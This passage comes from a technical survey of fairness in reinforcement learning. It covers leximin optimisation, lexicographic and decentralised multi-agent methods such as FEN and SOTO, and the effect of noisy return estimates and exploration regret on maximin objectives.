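The programmes above require a table of states and actions. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, show that an algorithm can find a leximin solution without one, as long as it can call a solver that maximises any non-negative weighted sum of the recipients' utilities. They start with a possibly enormous set of deterministic options and look for a lottery over them whose expected utilities are leximin-optimal. Their method runs the ordered-outcomes algorithm and handles each stage as follows:

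1. It guesses a value for z_t and refines the guess by binary search.
2. For each guess, it asks for the smallest total probability with which a lottery could meet the constraints on sums. If the answer is at most 1, the guess is achievable, and any leftover probability goes to an option that gives everyone zero.
3. This linear programme has one variable per option, which may be far too many. Its dual has only t(n+1) variables, which determine a weight for each recipient. The dual has one main constraint per option, which says that the option's weighted utility must not exceed 1.
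4. The ellipsoid method can solve the dual if it has a way to find a broken constraint whenever there is one. The option with the highest weighted utility breaks its constraint if any option does, and finding that option is exactly what the solver can do.

The number of calls to the solver and the number of options in the final lottery both grow only polynomially with n. For example, when several people share indivisible goods and each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items, giving each item to whoever has the highest weighted value for it maximises the weighted sum. The reduction turns this rule into an efficient method for finding a leximin lottery, even though finding the single allocation with the highest minimum value is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists for it.

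If the solver reaches only a fraction α of the best weighted sum, the lottery is an "α-leximin-approximation", meaning that its expected returns rank at least as high under leximin as α times the returns of any alternative. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than their 2023 definition, and the difference can be large. With α = 0.9, the solution (2, 5.57, 5.57) shrinks to (1.8, 5.01, 5.01). Returns of (1.81, 1.81, 1.81) rank above that because their lowest value is higher, and leximin considers the other values only to break ties. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but with an inexact solver the guarantee may cover only the worst-off recipient.

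### A reinforcement learner as the solver

In reinforcement learning, the options would be deterministic policies. Even a problem with ten states and four actions per state has about a million of them. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could be the solver, since the solver only has to maximise weighted sums. Park and colleagues use ordinary learning in much the same way to search for weights, but only for the first stage of leximin.

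The result would be a list of trained policies with a probability for each, such as 1/7 for X and 6/7 for Y. Hartman and colleagues guarantee fairness only in expectation, before a policy is drawn, so a single run can still leave an agent with nothing. Averaging the policies' occupancy measures gives a single policy with the same expected returns, but this is simple only when the states fit in a table.

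The reduction also assumes non-negative utilities, and Hartman and colleagues leave negative ones as an open question. Waiting times at a road junction, for instance, count as negative rewards. Adding a large enough constant to the returns would make them all non-negative but weaken the guarantee. If the constant is 100, a return of 2 becomes 102, and a solver with α = 0.9 could lose about 10, which is more than all the differences between the recipients in the example.

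The main obstacle is probably the solver. Tabular Q-learning approaches the optimum under standard conditions, but a deep learner usually has no known α and may do well for some weights and badly for others. Each call to the solver would also require a full training run, and the ellipsoid method makes many calls at each stage. The method also needs each policy's exact return for each recipient, which a learner can only estimate. The reduction shows that leximin is not fundamentally harder than maximising weighted sums, but it isn't yet practical for deep learning.

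### When the order of priority is fixed in advance

Lexicographic reinforcement learning also maximises returns in sequence, but the designer decides the order before training. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train policies that maximise a first reward, then a second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. A typical use is to put safety first and performance second.

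Their value-based method learns a separate Q-function for each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best (this τ is not a temperature). From these it keeps the actions within τ of the best for the second reward, and does the same for each remaining reward. The proof of convergence requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which nobody knows beforehand. Taken literally, this condition rules out exact ties, so the second reward would never affect which action is chosen. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference. They also guarantee that, for any τ, the eventual loss on each of the first two rewards is at most about τ/(1−γ).

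Their policy-gradient method trains on all the rewards at once but at different speeds. It optimises the first reward fastest and improves the second more slowly, without letting the first fall by more than a small tolerance. Adjustable multipliers enforce these constraints, so each update still uses a single weighted sum of the objectives.

Neither method computes leximin, because which recipient is worst off depends on the policy. In the three-recipient example, ranking the recipients in the order first, second, third gives policy Y, while the order first, third, second gives policy X. No order gives the mixture that leximin selects. In the one-state problem, ranking the first recipient highest gives returns of 30 and 0.

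*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that a linear programme with a fixed order of objectives has the same solutions as one weighted sum, if each objective's weight is a large enough multiple of the next. The sums L_1, L_2, …, L_n have a fixed order under leximin, so sufficiently steep Gini weights find the leximin solution for any one known finite problem, even though no list of weights reproduces the leximin ranking in general.

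A deep leximin learner could therefore use L_1 to L_n as the successive objectives in the policy-gradient method. The gradient of L_k is the sum of the gradients of the k lowest returns, except at ties. However, Skalse and colleagues assume that each objective comes from its own reward function, so their convergence theorem doesn't cover this learner.

In their experiments on random problems with 256 or 512 states, training time grew more slowly than the number of rewards, which is encouraging for a method with n stages. But in a simulation of a car crossing a busy junction, every method had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, yet still improved its second objective. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. For leximin, it would mean helping better-off recipients after failing to help the worst off.

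*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports another failure, in which an older lexicographic form of Q-learning never reached the goal of a maze. The maze's first objective depended only on where the agent ended up, while the second gave rewards along the way. A policy-gradient alternative solved the maze in at least some training runs.

### No recent deep-learning experiment on leximin

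No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a deep reinforcement learner on leximin itself. The closest lead is a remark in *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) that earlier work studied lexicographic max-min, generalised Gini welfare and proportional fairness using two neural sub-networks, for efficiency and equity. The remark gives no results and doesn't specify whether that system handled leximin exactly or approximately.

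Recent methods optimise objectives related to leximin, but not leximin itself. *DECAF* (2025), which trains agents to share resources, tests alpha-fairness, generalised Gini welfare and maximin. Because the minimum alone gives a learner little guidance, *DECAF* splits each change in the minimum among the agents according to how much each contributed. Theory for training language models on human feedback has a similar gap. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for learning one policy from several groups' preferences under total, Nash and maximin welfare, but not leximin.

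One likely reason is that researchers usually start from a welfare function, as *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does. By Moulin's result, no such function represents leximin, so this approach cannot produce a leximin objective. A deep leximin learner would instead need several training stages or several constrained objectives, and a way to decide when each stage is accurate enough to move on.

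## Fair policies when each agent learns and acts on its own

In most of the methods described so far, one learner sees every return and chooses every action, as a base station does for its phones. In other systems, the recipients are separate machines that learn and act on their own. Suppose a red robot and a blue robot share a charging point. At each step, each robot either approaches it or waits. A robot that approaches alone gains 1 unit of charge, but if both approach, they block each other and neither gains any.

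Neither robot knows how much charge the other has received, so neither can tell which of them is worse off. Each robot's best action also keeps changing as the other learns. If the blue robot mostly waits, the red one learns to approach every time, but this stops working once the blue robot starts approaching too. Fairness also requires a robot to wait when approaching would bring it charge, and a robot that learns only from its own reward has no reason to do that.

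Engineers can train such agents in two ways. In central training with separate execution, the agents pool information such as rewards and observations while they learn, but afterwards each acts only on its own observations. This suits robots that a single owner trains together in a simulator. In fully decentralised training, each agent learns only from its own experience and messages from nearby agents. This may be necessary if the agents belong to different owners or keep learning after deployment.

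### Policies without a shared coin

A central controller could toss a coin at each step and send the winner to the charging point, which would give each robot 1/2 a unit per step on average. If the robots randomise separately, with the red one approaching with probability p and the blue one with probability q, they gain p(1−q) and q(1−p) on average. The lower of these is at most 1/4, which the robots reach when p and q are both 1/2. They could still average 1/2 a unit each by taking turns, but they would need a shared clock and an agreement about who goes first.

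With separate policies, small improvements are also no longer guaranteed to lead to the best minimum. If the red robot always approaches and the blue one always waits, the blue robot gains nothing, and neither robot can change this by changing only its own policy. The earlier guarantee relied on averaging occupancy measures, but averaging "only red approaches" with "only blue approaches" gives the shared coin flip, which separate policies can't reproduce.

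Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, measured how much separate execution can cost. They start from a central policy that maximises

min_i J_i + (ε/n) Σ_i J_i,

where ε is a small positive number. The second term breaks ties between policies with the same minimum, so the result is always Pareto-optimal. Each agent's own policy then consists of the probabilities that the central policy gives to that agent's actions, whatever the others do. In the charging example, each robot would approach half the time. The central policy's score is an upper limit on what any separate policies can achieve, and the score of the derived policies is a lower limit on the best. If the two are close, little is lost. They coincide when the central policy is deterministic, though each agent must still observe the whole state.

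The tie-breaking term doesn't produce leximin. In the earlier example, policy X gives (2, 3, 9) and policy Y gives (2, 6, 5). The term selects X because its total is higher, so the second recipient gets 3 instead of the 5.57 it would get under leximin. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) makes the same objection in general terms, that the outcome may not be fair among the agents other than the worst-off one.

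Zhang and Shah compute the central policy by planning with known rewards and transition probabilities, rather than learning it. Their faster algorithm is an early version of the game between a policy and adjustable weights on the agents. It starts with one policy and one agent, and solves this small game for the best mixture of policies and the weights that minimize its weighted return. It then adds the agent with the lowest return under that mixture and the best policy for those weights, and repeats the process until neither addition changes the result.

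In a simulated factory with four agents and 20 resources, the policy that maximized total return gave the agents between 117 and 444 each, for a total of 1,036. The fair policy gave each agent 251, which more than doubled the lowest return and reduced the total by about 3%, to 1,002. An exact linear programme took 22 minutes to find the fair policy, while the faster algorithm took 35 seconds to find a policy that gave the worst-off agent 240.

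All these figures are for central policies. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* called its discussion of decentralised policies out of place, because the bound holds for any optimal central policy and was already known.

### Building fairness into each agent's own reward

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a private reason to share. Let u_i be agent i's average reward per step so far, and ū the mean of these averages over all agents. In their system, FEN (for "Fair-Efficient Network"), each agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of

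(ū/c) / (ε + |u_i/ū − 1|),

where c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step and ε is 0.1. The numerator rewards making full use of the resource, and the denominator penalises distance from the mean. If c is 1 and ū is 0.2, an agent at the mean gets 2, while an agent with 0.3 gets only 0.33. The agent with 0.3 therefore has a reason to let others use the resource.

This reward favours equality more than maximin does. Suppose one agent can never get more than 0.25, while another could get 0.40 without taking anything from the first. At (0.25, 0.40), both have a fair-efficient reward of 0.98. If the better-off agent stops at 0.25, both rewards rise to 2.5, even though that agent gets 0.15 less and the other gains nothing.

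Jiang and Lu prove that their optimum is Pareto-optimal and gives equal shares, but the proof assumes that agents can divide the resource over time in any proportion. Zimmer and colleagues point out that agents may not have equal access. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) found the formula fairly arbitrary, since many other formulas would satisfy the same propositions.

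An agent needs ū to compute its reward. With many agents, FEN estimates ū by gossip. Each agent starts with its own u_i as its estimate. In each round, it takes the difference between each neighbour's estimate and its own, multiplies it by 1/(d+1), and adds the results to its estimate. Here d is the larger of the two agents' numbers of neighbours. Suppose three agents stand in a line and have averages of 0, 0.3 and 0.9. After one round their estimates are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and after two they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum of the estimates never changes, so they approach the true mean of 0.4.

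Another reviewer disputed the label "fully decentralised", because agents still need other agents' utilities, which are generally private. Gossip limits who has to reveal this information to whom, but doesn't remove the need for it.

Each FEN agent also has a hierarchy of policies. Every 25 or 50 steps, a controller picks one of four sub-policies, which chooses the actions. The first sub-policy maximises the agent's own reward. The other three are rewarded for reaching situations where the controller is likely to pick them, and for varied actions, so that they learn distinct behaviours. Only the controller trains on the fair-efficient reward. After training, it mostly chose the first sub-policy when its agent was below the mean and the others when it was above.

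### Learning self-interest before fairness

Zimmer and colleagues keep the welfare function explicit instead of replacing it with a new reward. Their agents can maximise generalised Gini welfare, alpha-fairness or another welfare function with a usable gradient. Zimmer and colleagues also distinguish agents, such as a traffic-light controller, from their users, such as the drivers at its junction.

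Each agent estimates the advantage of its latest action for its own users, meaning how much better the result was than it expected. The agents share these estimates, and each adds them up using the welfare weights. If the sum is positive, the agent makes its own action more likely. Suppose the red robot has more charge than the blue one, so the Gini weights are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue. If the red robot approaches, and the advantages are +0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue, the weighted sum is −0.17, so the red robot becomes less likely to approach.

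The sum is a noisy signal, because the blue robot's bad result may have had nothing to do with the red robot. An agent that learns only from this sum can forget how to do its own job. SOTO ("Self-Oriented Team-Oriented networks") therefore gives each agent two policies. The self-oriented policy trains only on the agent's own users. The team-oriented policy trains on welfare, and its inputs include the returns of neighbouring agents and the self-oriented policy's action probabilities. Agents always act on the self-oriented policy at first, but the probability of doing so falls steadily, reaching zero halfway through training.

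Agents send their advantages to every other agent in central training, but only to their neighbours in the fully decentralised version, where an agent therefore ignores any harm it does further away. On a 10-by-10 grid of junctions with one user group each, an agent with four neighbours sends about 103 numbers per step in the central version and 8 in the decentralised one.

Zimmer and colleagues argue that FEN needs more communication in large systems because gossip takes more rounds than the longest path between two agents. On this grid, each gossip estimate takes at least 72 messages. However, agents in Jiang and Lu's algorithm update the estimate only when the controller makes a choice, every 25 or 50 steps. The average is therefore roughly 1.5 to 3 messages per step, fewer than SOTO sends.

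SOTO's convergence theorem guarantees that welfare comes within a certain distance of the optimum. This distance depends on errors in the estimated returns and advantages, and on how each agent's actions affect other agents, which each agent's own estimates leave out. But these effects make fairness difficult here. If each agent served one user and didn't affect the others, every agent could simply maximise its own return.

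The theorem also assumes that returns are concave in the policy's parameters, but an ordinary return isn't concave even in the action probabilities, as an example in the first section showed. The proof requires the welfare weights to change smoothly as returns change, but Gini weights jump whenever two recipients swap ranks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the neural networks and Gini weights used in the experiments.

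### Does the objective or the architecture help the worst off?

Jiang and Lu used three tasks. In job scheduling, four agents share one resource on a small grid, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the resource. In the "Matthew effect" task, ten agents eat ghosts and grow larger and faster with each one, so early winners tend to keep winning. In the factory task, five agents collect gems to make different parts, and each product needs one part from every agent, so the number of products equals the number of parts made by the least productive agent.

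| Training objective | Scheduling: lowest | Scheduling: total | Ghosts: lowest | Ghosts: total | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 791 | 19 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.84 | 2 | 527 | 9 |
| Minimum | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Minimum plus 0.01 × average | 0.09 | 0.63 | 1 | 441 | 23 |
| Fair-efficient reward, no hierarchy | 0.10 | 0.57 | 23 | 251 | 15 |
| FEN | 0.18 | 0.90 | 79 | 830 | 48 |

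FEN had the highest minimum in all three tasks. In the factory, 700 gems are enough for at most 58 products, and FEN agents made 48. Replacing the exact mean with gossip, which needs less communication, made little difference. The lowest ghost count was then 76 and the total 841.

The agents trained directly on the minimum did badly because they failed to optimize it. An optimal maximin policy has, by definition, a minimum at least as high as FEN's, so their results don't count against maximin as an objective. All of them received the same signal, which changed only when the worst-off agent's result did. In the ghost task the minimum was nearly always close to zero, so they had almost nothing to learn from and ate fewer ghosts than the 84 eaten by agents acting at random. A central policy can copy any set of separate policies, but one trained on the minimum did no better in job scheduling,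 where its worst-off agent got 0 and the total was 0.12.

A reviewer asked whether the hierarchy alone could explain FEN's results. The published job-scheduling experiments tested this by adding the same hierarchy to agents trained on other objectives. The hierarchy raised the worst-off agent's result from 0.07 to 0.09 when agents were trained on the minimum, from 0.09 to 0.11 when they were trained on both the minimum and the average, and from 0.10 to 0.18 when they were trained on the fair-efficient reward. Neither the hierarchy nor the fair-efficient reward achieved much alone, and differences of 0.02 are within the spread between runs.

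In the ghost task, the fair-efficient reward without the hierarchy raised the lowest count to 23, while no other objective got it above 2. In the factory, however, agents trained this way made fewer products than selfish ones. When Jiang and Lu replaced the three trained non-selfish sub-policies with random actions, the lowest ghost count fell only from 79 to 66. Most of the benefit in the ghost task therefore seems to come from agents being able to switch self-interest off, rather than from the behaviours the other sub-policies learned.

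Zimmer and colleagues tested a simpler version of their architecture that removed the self-oriented policy but kept the welfare function and the information about neighbours. In the ghost task, SOTO beat this version on both total and fairness, with Gini welfare and with alpha-fairness, and under both kinds of training. Replacing the trained self-oriented policy with an untrained, random one gave worse results, so the benefit came from what the policy had learned and not just from the extra inputs. Fully training the self-oriented policy before training for fairness used data less efficiently than switching gradually.

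Changing only the welfare function can also help. On job scheduling, two methods with a central critic (a network that estimates returns from all agents' information) achieved the most equal results of the methods compared when they maximised Gini welfare. Both did poorly in the ghost task, which has ten agents instead of four. Changing the objective may therefore be enough in a small problem, while larger ones also need an architecture that lets agents learn to optimise it.

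In the ghost task, SOTO with halving Gini weights had a higher total and a higher minimum than FEN. Zimmer and colleagues also tested the methods on nine traffic lights in a 3-by-3 grid of junctions and on 16 computers sharing a data centre's bandwidth. On the traffic grid, SOTO had the lowest waiting times, and its decentralised version beat FEN on total waiting, the longest wait at any junction, and equality. In the data centre, it shared bandwidth more evenly than FEN and did well on the total, though a fixed rule that gave every computer the same bandwidth was the most even.

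FEN's total waiting time was even worse than with random actions, but its formula seems unsuitable for negative rewards such as waiting times. If ū is −10 and c is 1, an agent at the mean gets −100, while one 50% away gets only −16.7, so the formula rewards inequality. Unless Zimmer and colleagues adapted the formula, the traffic results are weak evidence of how FEN would handle unequal access when rewards are positive.

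### Making fairness a constraint

A fixed fairness bonus in the reward doesn't guarantee any particular level of fairness. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, let the designer state the level instead. Their agents are a simulated hospital team, and what they share is work. If agent i has completed w_i tasks, the Jain index is

F(w) = (Σ_i w_i)² / (n Σ_i w_i²).

The fairness measure F equals 1 when all n agents have done the same amount and 1/n when one agent has done everything. The agents maximise the team's reward subject to F being at least a threshold τ. Apart from a constant, training adds λF to the reward, raising λ when F is below τ and lowering it when F is above τ.

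The Jain index measures how evenly work is divided, so it can rise even when agents are worse off. Workloads of (4, 1, 1) score 0.67 and workloads of (4, 4, 4) score 1, although the second gives two agents more work and the other no less. If work is a burden, a maximin objective would minimize the largest workload. All agents also receive the same team reward, so their returns can't differ, and the closest measure of total return is the team's success rate.

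Ekpo and colleagues used three agents with different skills that had to fetch equipment, give chest compressions and deliver rescue breaths in the right order. The method trains the agents centrally with QMIX, which learns to combine their separate values into one team value, and each agent then acts on its own. Without any fairness term, the team succeeded in 83% of episodes with a Jain index of 0.33, the lowest possible value with three agents. A fixed λ of 30 raised these to 90% and 0.47. With τ at 0.85, the adaptive method gave 86% and 0.93, so it divided the work much more evenly than the fixed λ did, with slightly less success.

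At τ = 0.75, Ekpo and colleagues report that 99% of episodes met the threshold, but that the mean Jain index was only 0.67. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the mean would have to be at least 0.74, so the success measure and the index must come from different calculations or different data.

The result at τ = 0.85 is also hard to explain. In every run, λ ended at its cap of 20, where the adaptive method works like a fixed bonus. Yet fixed values of 10 and 30 gave indices of 0.43 and 0.47. If the fixed bonuses use the same index, the gain must come from raising λ gradually during training rather than from its final value. The theory can't confirm this because it assumes a convex problem, and Ekpo and colleagues acknowledge that neural-network policies typically violate this assumption.

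### How much agents have to care about each other

The methods above assume that every agent follows the fair training procedure. Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on proportional fairness, ask how much agents have to care about others before cooperation becomes stable. Each agent i maximises

ln J_i + α Σ_(j≠i) ln J_j,

where α is now a level of altruism. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it maximises the group's proportional fairness.

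They first consider a single round between two players, who each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R. If one defects, the defector gets T and the other player S. Mutual cooperation is stable if neither player gains by defecting alone, which requires

α ≥ (ln T − ln R) / (ln R − ln S).

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and a payoff of P = 2 for mutual defection, the threshold is 0.26. If the players added up plain payoffs instead of logarithms, it would be (T − R)/(R − S), or 0.5. The logarithm always lowers the threshold when T is above R, because it shrinks the defector's gain relative to the victim's loss.

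Agents don't necessarily learn an outcome just because it is stable. In this example, mutual defection also remains stable for any α below 1, so two altruistic learners that start by defecting may keep defecting.

The sequential experiment was the CleanUp comparison described earlier, in which agents trained for proportional fairness ate about three times as many apples as agents trained to maximize the total. Each agent saw only the area around it, but its updates used every other agent's advantage and expected return, so training needs information from the whole group, as it does in the later alpha-fair method. The CleanUp comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than the FEN and SOTO comparisons do, because both groups of agents used the same basic algorithm.

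Xu and colleagues don't report a number for the worst-off agent's return, though the seven fair agents' curves lie close together in the main comparison. When they varied α, the Gini index stayed between 0.05 and 0.2. One agent could still be neglected in that range, because the index is only 0.14 if one agent gets nothing and the other six share equally. The total fell at α = 0.2, probably because fewer agents were willing to clean. They also note that apples regrew quickly enough for seven agents to put little pressure on the supply, so the experiment provides little evidence about fairness under real scarcity.

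### When some agents don't cooperate

None of these experiments appears to mix fair agents with selfish ones. In job scheduling, a selfish agent would likely reach the resource and stay there, leaving the others with nothing whatever their objective, because two agents can't occupy the same square. In the hospital team, if one of the three agents does no work, the Jain index can't exceed 0.67. With τ at 0.75 or 0.85, λ would then rise to its cap, and the two working agents would lose reward for something they can't change.

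False reports could do damage too. Suppose four FEN agents each have 0.2, but one reports 0. The others compute a mean of 0.15 and appear to be a third above it. An honest agent acting alone could match the reported mean by cutting its use to 0.133, but if all three do so, the mean falls to 0.1 and they are again a third above it. The agent that lied can take what they give up. SOTO is vulnerable in a similar way, because an agent that reports the lowest return gets the largest Gini weight.

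Fair objectives can offer some protection when agents can respond to a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an altruist who counts plain payoffs cooperates with a defector whenever α is above 0.5, and gets 1 while the defector gets 4. If the agent counts the logarithms of payoffs instead, and α is between 0.26 and 1, it cooperates with a cooperator but defects against a defector. A maximin agent does the same, because the lower of the two payoffs is 3 rather than 1 if it cooperates with a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 if it defects against a defector. In CleanUp, however, agents that stop cleaning in response to a defector would also deprive everyone else of apples.

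An agent that does nothing causes a different problem for maximin. If one of the ten agents in the ghost task never moves, it may eat nothing, and the minimum return then stays at zero whatever the other nine do. A learner that trains on the minimum gets no signal in that case. Leximin would treat the idle agent's return as fixed at zero and raise the next-lowest return, and Gini welfare would still give the other nine agents some weight.

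## When the estimate of who is worst off is noisy

Most of the methods above compare returns as if they were exact. In practice, the learner estimates each recipient's return by running a policy for a number of episodes and averaging the results. The typical error in this average is its standard error, which is the standard deviation of returns across episodes divided by the square root of the number of episodes. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many episodes.

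Errors in different recipients' estimated returns partly cancel out in the average but not in the minimum, which depends on a single extreme value. As a result, the estimated minimum tends to be too low, the learner may try to help the wrong recipient, and under leximin a tiny error in estimating the lowest return can cause large losses for everyone else.

### The estimated minimum is too low

Suppose ten recipients all have a true return of 5, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.1. The lowest estimate is the one with the most negative error, and on average it is about 1.5 standard errors too low, at 4.85. This bias grows to 2.5 standard errors with 100 recipients and 3.2 with 1,000. It almost disappears if one recipient's true return is far below the rest, because the errors then rarely change who has the lowest estimate.

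The bias can change how policies rank because it penalizes equal outcomes more. Suppose one policy gives 100 recipients 5 each, while another gives one of them 4.9 and the rest 6. The first policy has the higher minimum. But if each recipient's estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the estimated minimum averages 4.75 for the first policy and 4.9 for the second, so the learner will usually choose the second. Maximin solutions tend to have several recipients tied for last place, so the bias is largest for the policies the learner is meant to find.

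Averaging over more episodes reduces the bias, provided the learner averages each recipient's returns before taking the minimum. If it takes the minimum in each episode and then averages, it estimates the expected minimum return instead of the minimum expected return, and more episodes don't remove the difference.

The learner can also split its data, using half the episodes to pick the recipient who seems worst off and the other half to estimate that recipient's return. This removes the bias when all true returns are equal. Otherwise it makes the estimate too high on average, because the learner sometimes picks someone better off. With true returns of 2.0 and 2.1 and a standard error of 0.1, the ordinary estimate of the minimum is about 0.02 too low on average, and splitting the same data makes it about 0.03 too high.

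### The learner may help the wrong recipient

In that example, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.14, while the true difference is 0.1. The learner therefore gets the order wrong about 24% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes more than five times as many episodes, and reducing it to 1% takes nearly eleven times as many. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so telling apart returns of 2.00 and 2.01 takes 100 times as many episodes as telling apart 2.0 and 2.1.

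The mistake is less serious than it looks from these numbers, because the recipients that a learner confuses are usually about equally badly off. Here, a learner that always trains on the recipient with the lowest estimate would give the first recipient 76% of its updates and the second 24%. The soft minimum gives the same weights at a temperature of about 0.09. Noise therefore has a similar smoothing effect, but each update still serves only one recipient, and the amount of smoothing depends on the noise rather than the designer's choice.

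Uneven noise causes a more systematic error. Suppose ten recipients again have equal returns, but one estimate has a standard error of 0.3 and the others 0.05. The recipient with the noisy estimate will seem worst off about 40% of the time, and each of the others less than 7%. A learner that trains on the lowest estimate therefore favours recipients whose returns vary a lot or for whom it has little data.

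### The value of the minimum is cheap to learn

It can take many episodes to identify the worst-off recipient, but far fewer to estimate the minimum return. Suppose each recipient's estimate is within e of that recipient's true return. Then no estimate is more than e below the true minimum, and the worst-off recipient's estimate is at most e above it. So the lowest estimate is within e of the true minimum, even if it belongs to another recipient.

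The number of episodes follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over N episodes is off by more than e is at most 2exp(−2Ne²). The chance that at least one of n averages is off by that much is at most n times as large, whether or not the recipients' returns are correlated. To keep it below 5%, the learner needs

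N = ln(40n) / (2e²)

episodes. For an error of 0.05, that is about 740 episodes for one recipient, 1,200 for ten and 2,100 for 1,000.

The calculation assumes that each episode reveals every recipient's return. If each episode revealed only one, the learner would need 12,000 episodes for ten recipients and 2.1 million for 1,000. If returns ranged from 0 to 10, estimating them to within 0.05 would take a hundred times as many episodes. These figures are for evaluating one fixed policy, not for finding the best one.

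Generalised Gini welfare and the soft minimum are equally easy to estimate, because their weights on the recipients add up to 1. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* that some other welfare functions don't have this property. Nash welfare, written as a geometric mean, is one of them. If nine recipients have a return of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0. If the learner estimates the tenth return as 0.01 instead, the geometric mean becomes 0.63.

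### Leximin can jump

In the earlier leximin example, policy X gives three recipients (2, 3, 9), policy Y gives them (2, 6, 5), and the leximin mixture gives (2, 5.57, 5.57). If we add a policy V with true returns of (1.99, 2.02, 2.02), the leximin mixture doesn't change, because V is slightly worse for the first recipient and much worse for the other two.

Suppose the learner estimates V's minimum return as 2.01 instead of 1.99. V then appears to have the highest minimum, because no other policy or mixture reaches 2.01. The first stage therefore selects V, leaving the later stages no alternatives. The second and third recipients get 2.02 instead of 5.57 because of an error of 0.02 in another recipient's return. The learner's estimate of the best minimum is only 0.01 too high, so it can learn the minimum accurately and still do badly on leximin.

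More accurate estimates make such cases rarer but don't eliminate them, because the gap between V's first return and 2 could be smaller than any given error. Leximin can also jump this way when the returns are known exactly. If V really gave the first recipient 2.01, leximin would choose V and accept the losses to the other two.

### A stable definition of "approximately leximin"

*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found the same instability in supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A "lexifair" model minimises the highest error rate among several demographic groups, then the second highest, and so on.

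In a version of their example with three groups, one classifier has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. A model may choose between the classifiers at random. Any use of the second classifier raises the highest error rate, so the lexifair solution is to use only the first. But if the learner slightly overestimates the lowest achievable maximum error rate, at 50.1% instead of 50%, it can use each classifier half the time, which gives error rates of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. The second-highest error rate falls from 50% to 25%, but the third-highest rises from 0% to 25%.

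To decide whether a model is "approximately lexifair", Diana and colleagues compare it at each rank only with models that have passed the earlier ranks, and they allow some flexibility about which models pass. A model qualifies if there is *some* set of small allowances, which can differ between models and ranks, under which it is close to the best at every rank. The first classifier qualifies with allowances of zero, and the mixture qualifies with an allowance of a tenth of a point at the first rank. They don't require each sorted error rate to be close to its value in the exact solution, because that would reject the mixture, whose third error rate is 25 points off even though the learner's only mistake was a tenth of a point.

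Their algorithm is another game between a learner and an adversary. It limits the sum of error rates for every set of groups, much as the ordered-outcomes form of leximin constrains sums of the lowest returns. The number of constraints is exponential in the number of groups, but the adversary only has to sort the groups by error rate, because among sets of the same size, the one with the highest error rates violates its constraint the most.

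The advantage of the definition is that it carries over from the sample to the population. Suppose that, for every model, each group's error rate in the sample is within β of its true value. Diana and colleagues prove that if a model satisfies the sum-based version of their definition in the sample with tolerance δ, it also does so in the population with tolerance δ + 2ℓβ, where ℓ is the number of ranks. With ten ranks and a β of 0.05, this adds 1 to the tolerance, which allows the highest error rate to take any value. Adding only 0.1 would require a β of 0.005 and about 100 times as much data.

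The definition is also permissive. Policy V is exactly leximin under the misread returns, so any definition that carries over from estimates to true returns must count V as approximately leximin. Here, an allowance of −0.01 for every alternative excludes the mixture of X and Y, and an allowance of +0.01 admits V. Meeting the stable definition therefore shows that a small error could explain the choice of V, but it doesn't prevent the two recipients from losing 3.55 each.

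Hartman and colleagues' 2023 definition is more useful here. It rejects an outcome if another is substantially better at some rank and no worse at the lower ranks. It therefore rejects V, since the mixture is better at the first rank and far better at the second. It would also accept the mixture if V's first return really were 2.01, as long as the permitted error is at least 0.01. A learner that can't tell 1.99 from 2.01 can therefore satisfy the definition by choosing the mixture. However, their algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover returns estimated from samples.

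### How much exploration costs

A learner also affects people through the policies it tries while searching for a good one. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan measure the welfare lost during this search as regret, the difference between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the policy in use, summed over all episodes.

Their learner estimates the transition probabilities and keeps a margin of error for each. Before every episode, it finds the policy and the transition probabilities within those margins that together give the highest welfare, and then runs that policy. If the policy does as well as predicted, the learner loses little, and if it does worse, the learner gets data on the states it was wrong about.

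They prove the following bounds for T episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. The upper bounds apply to their algorithm, and the lower bounds apply to any algorithm on the hardest problems.

| Objective | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Generalised Gini welfare | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
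| Nash welfare (product of returns) | nH^(n+1)S√(AT) | n(H/2)^n √(SAT) |

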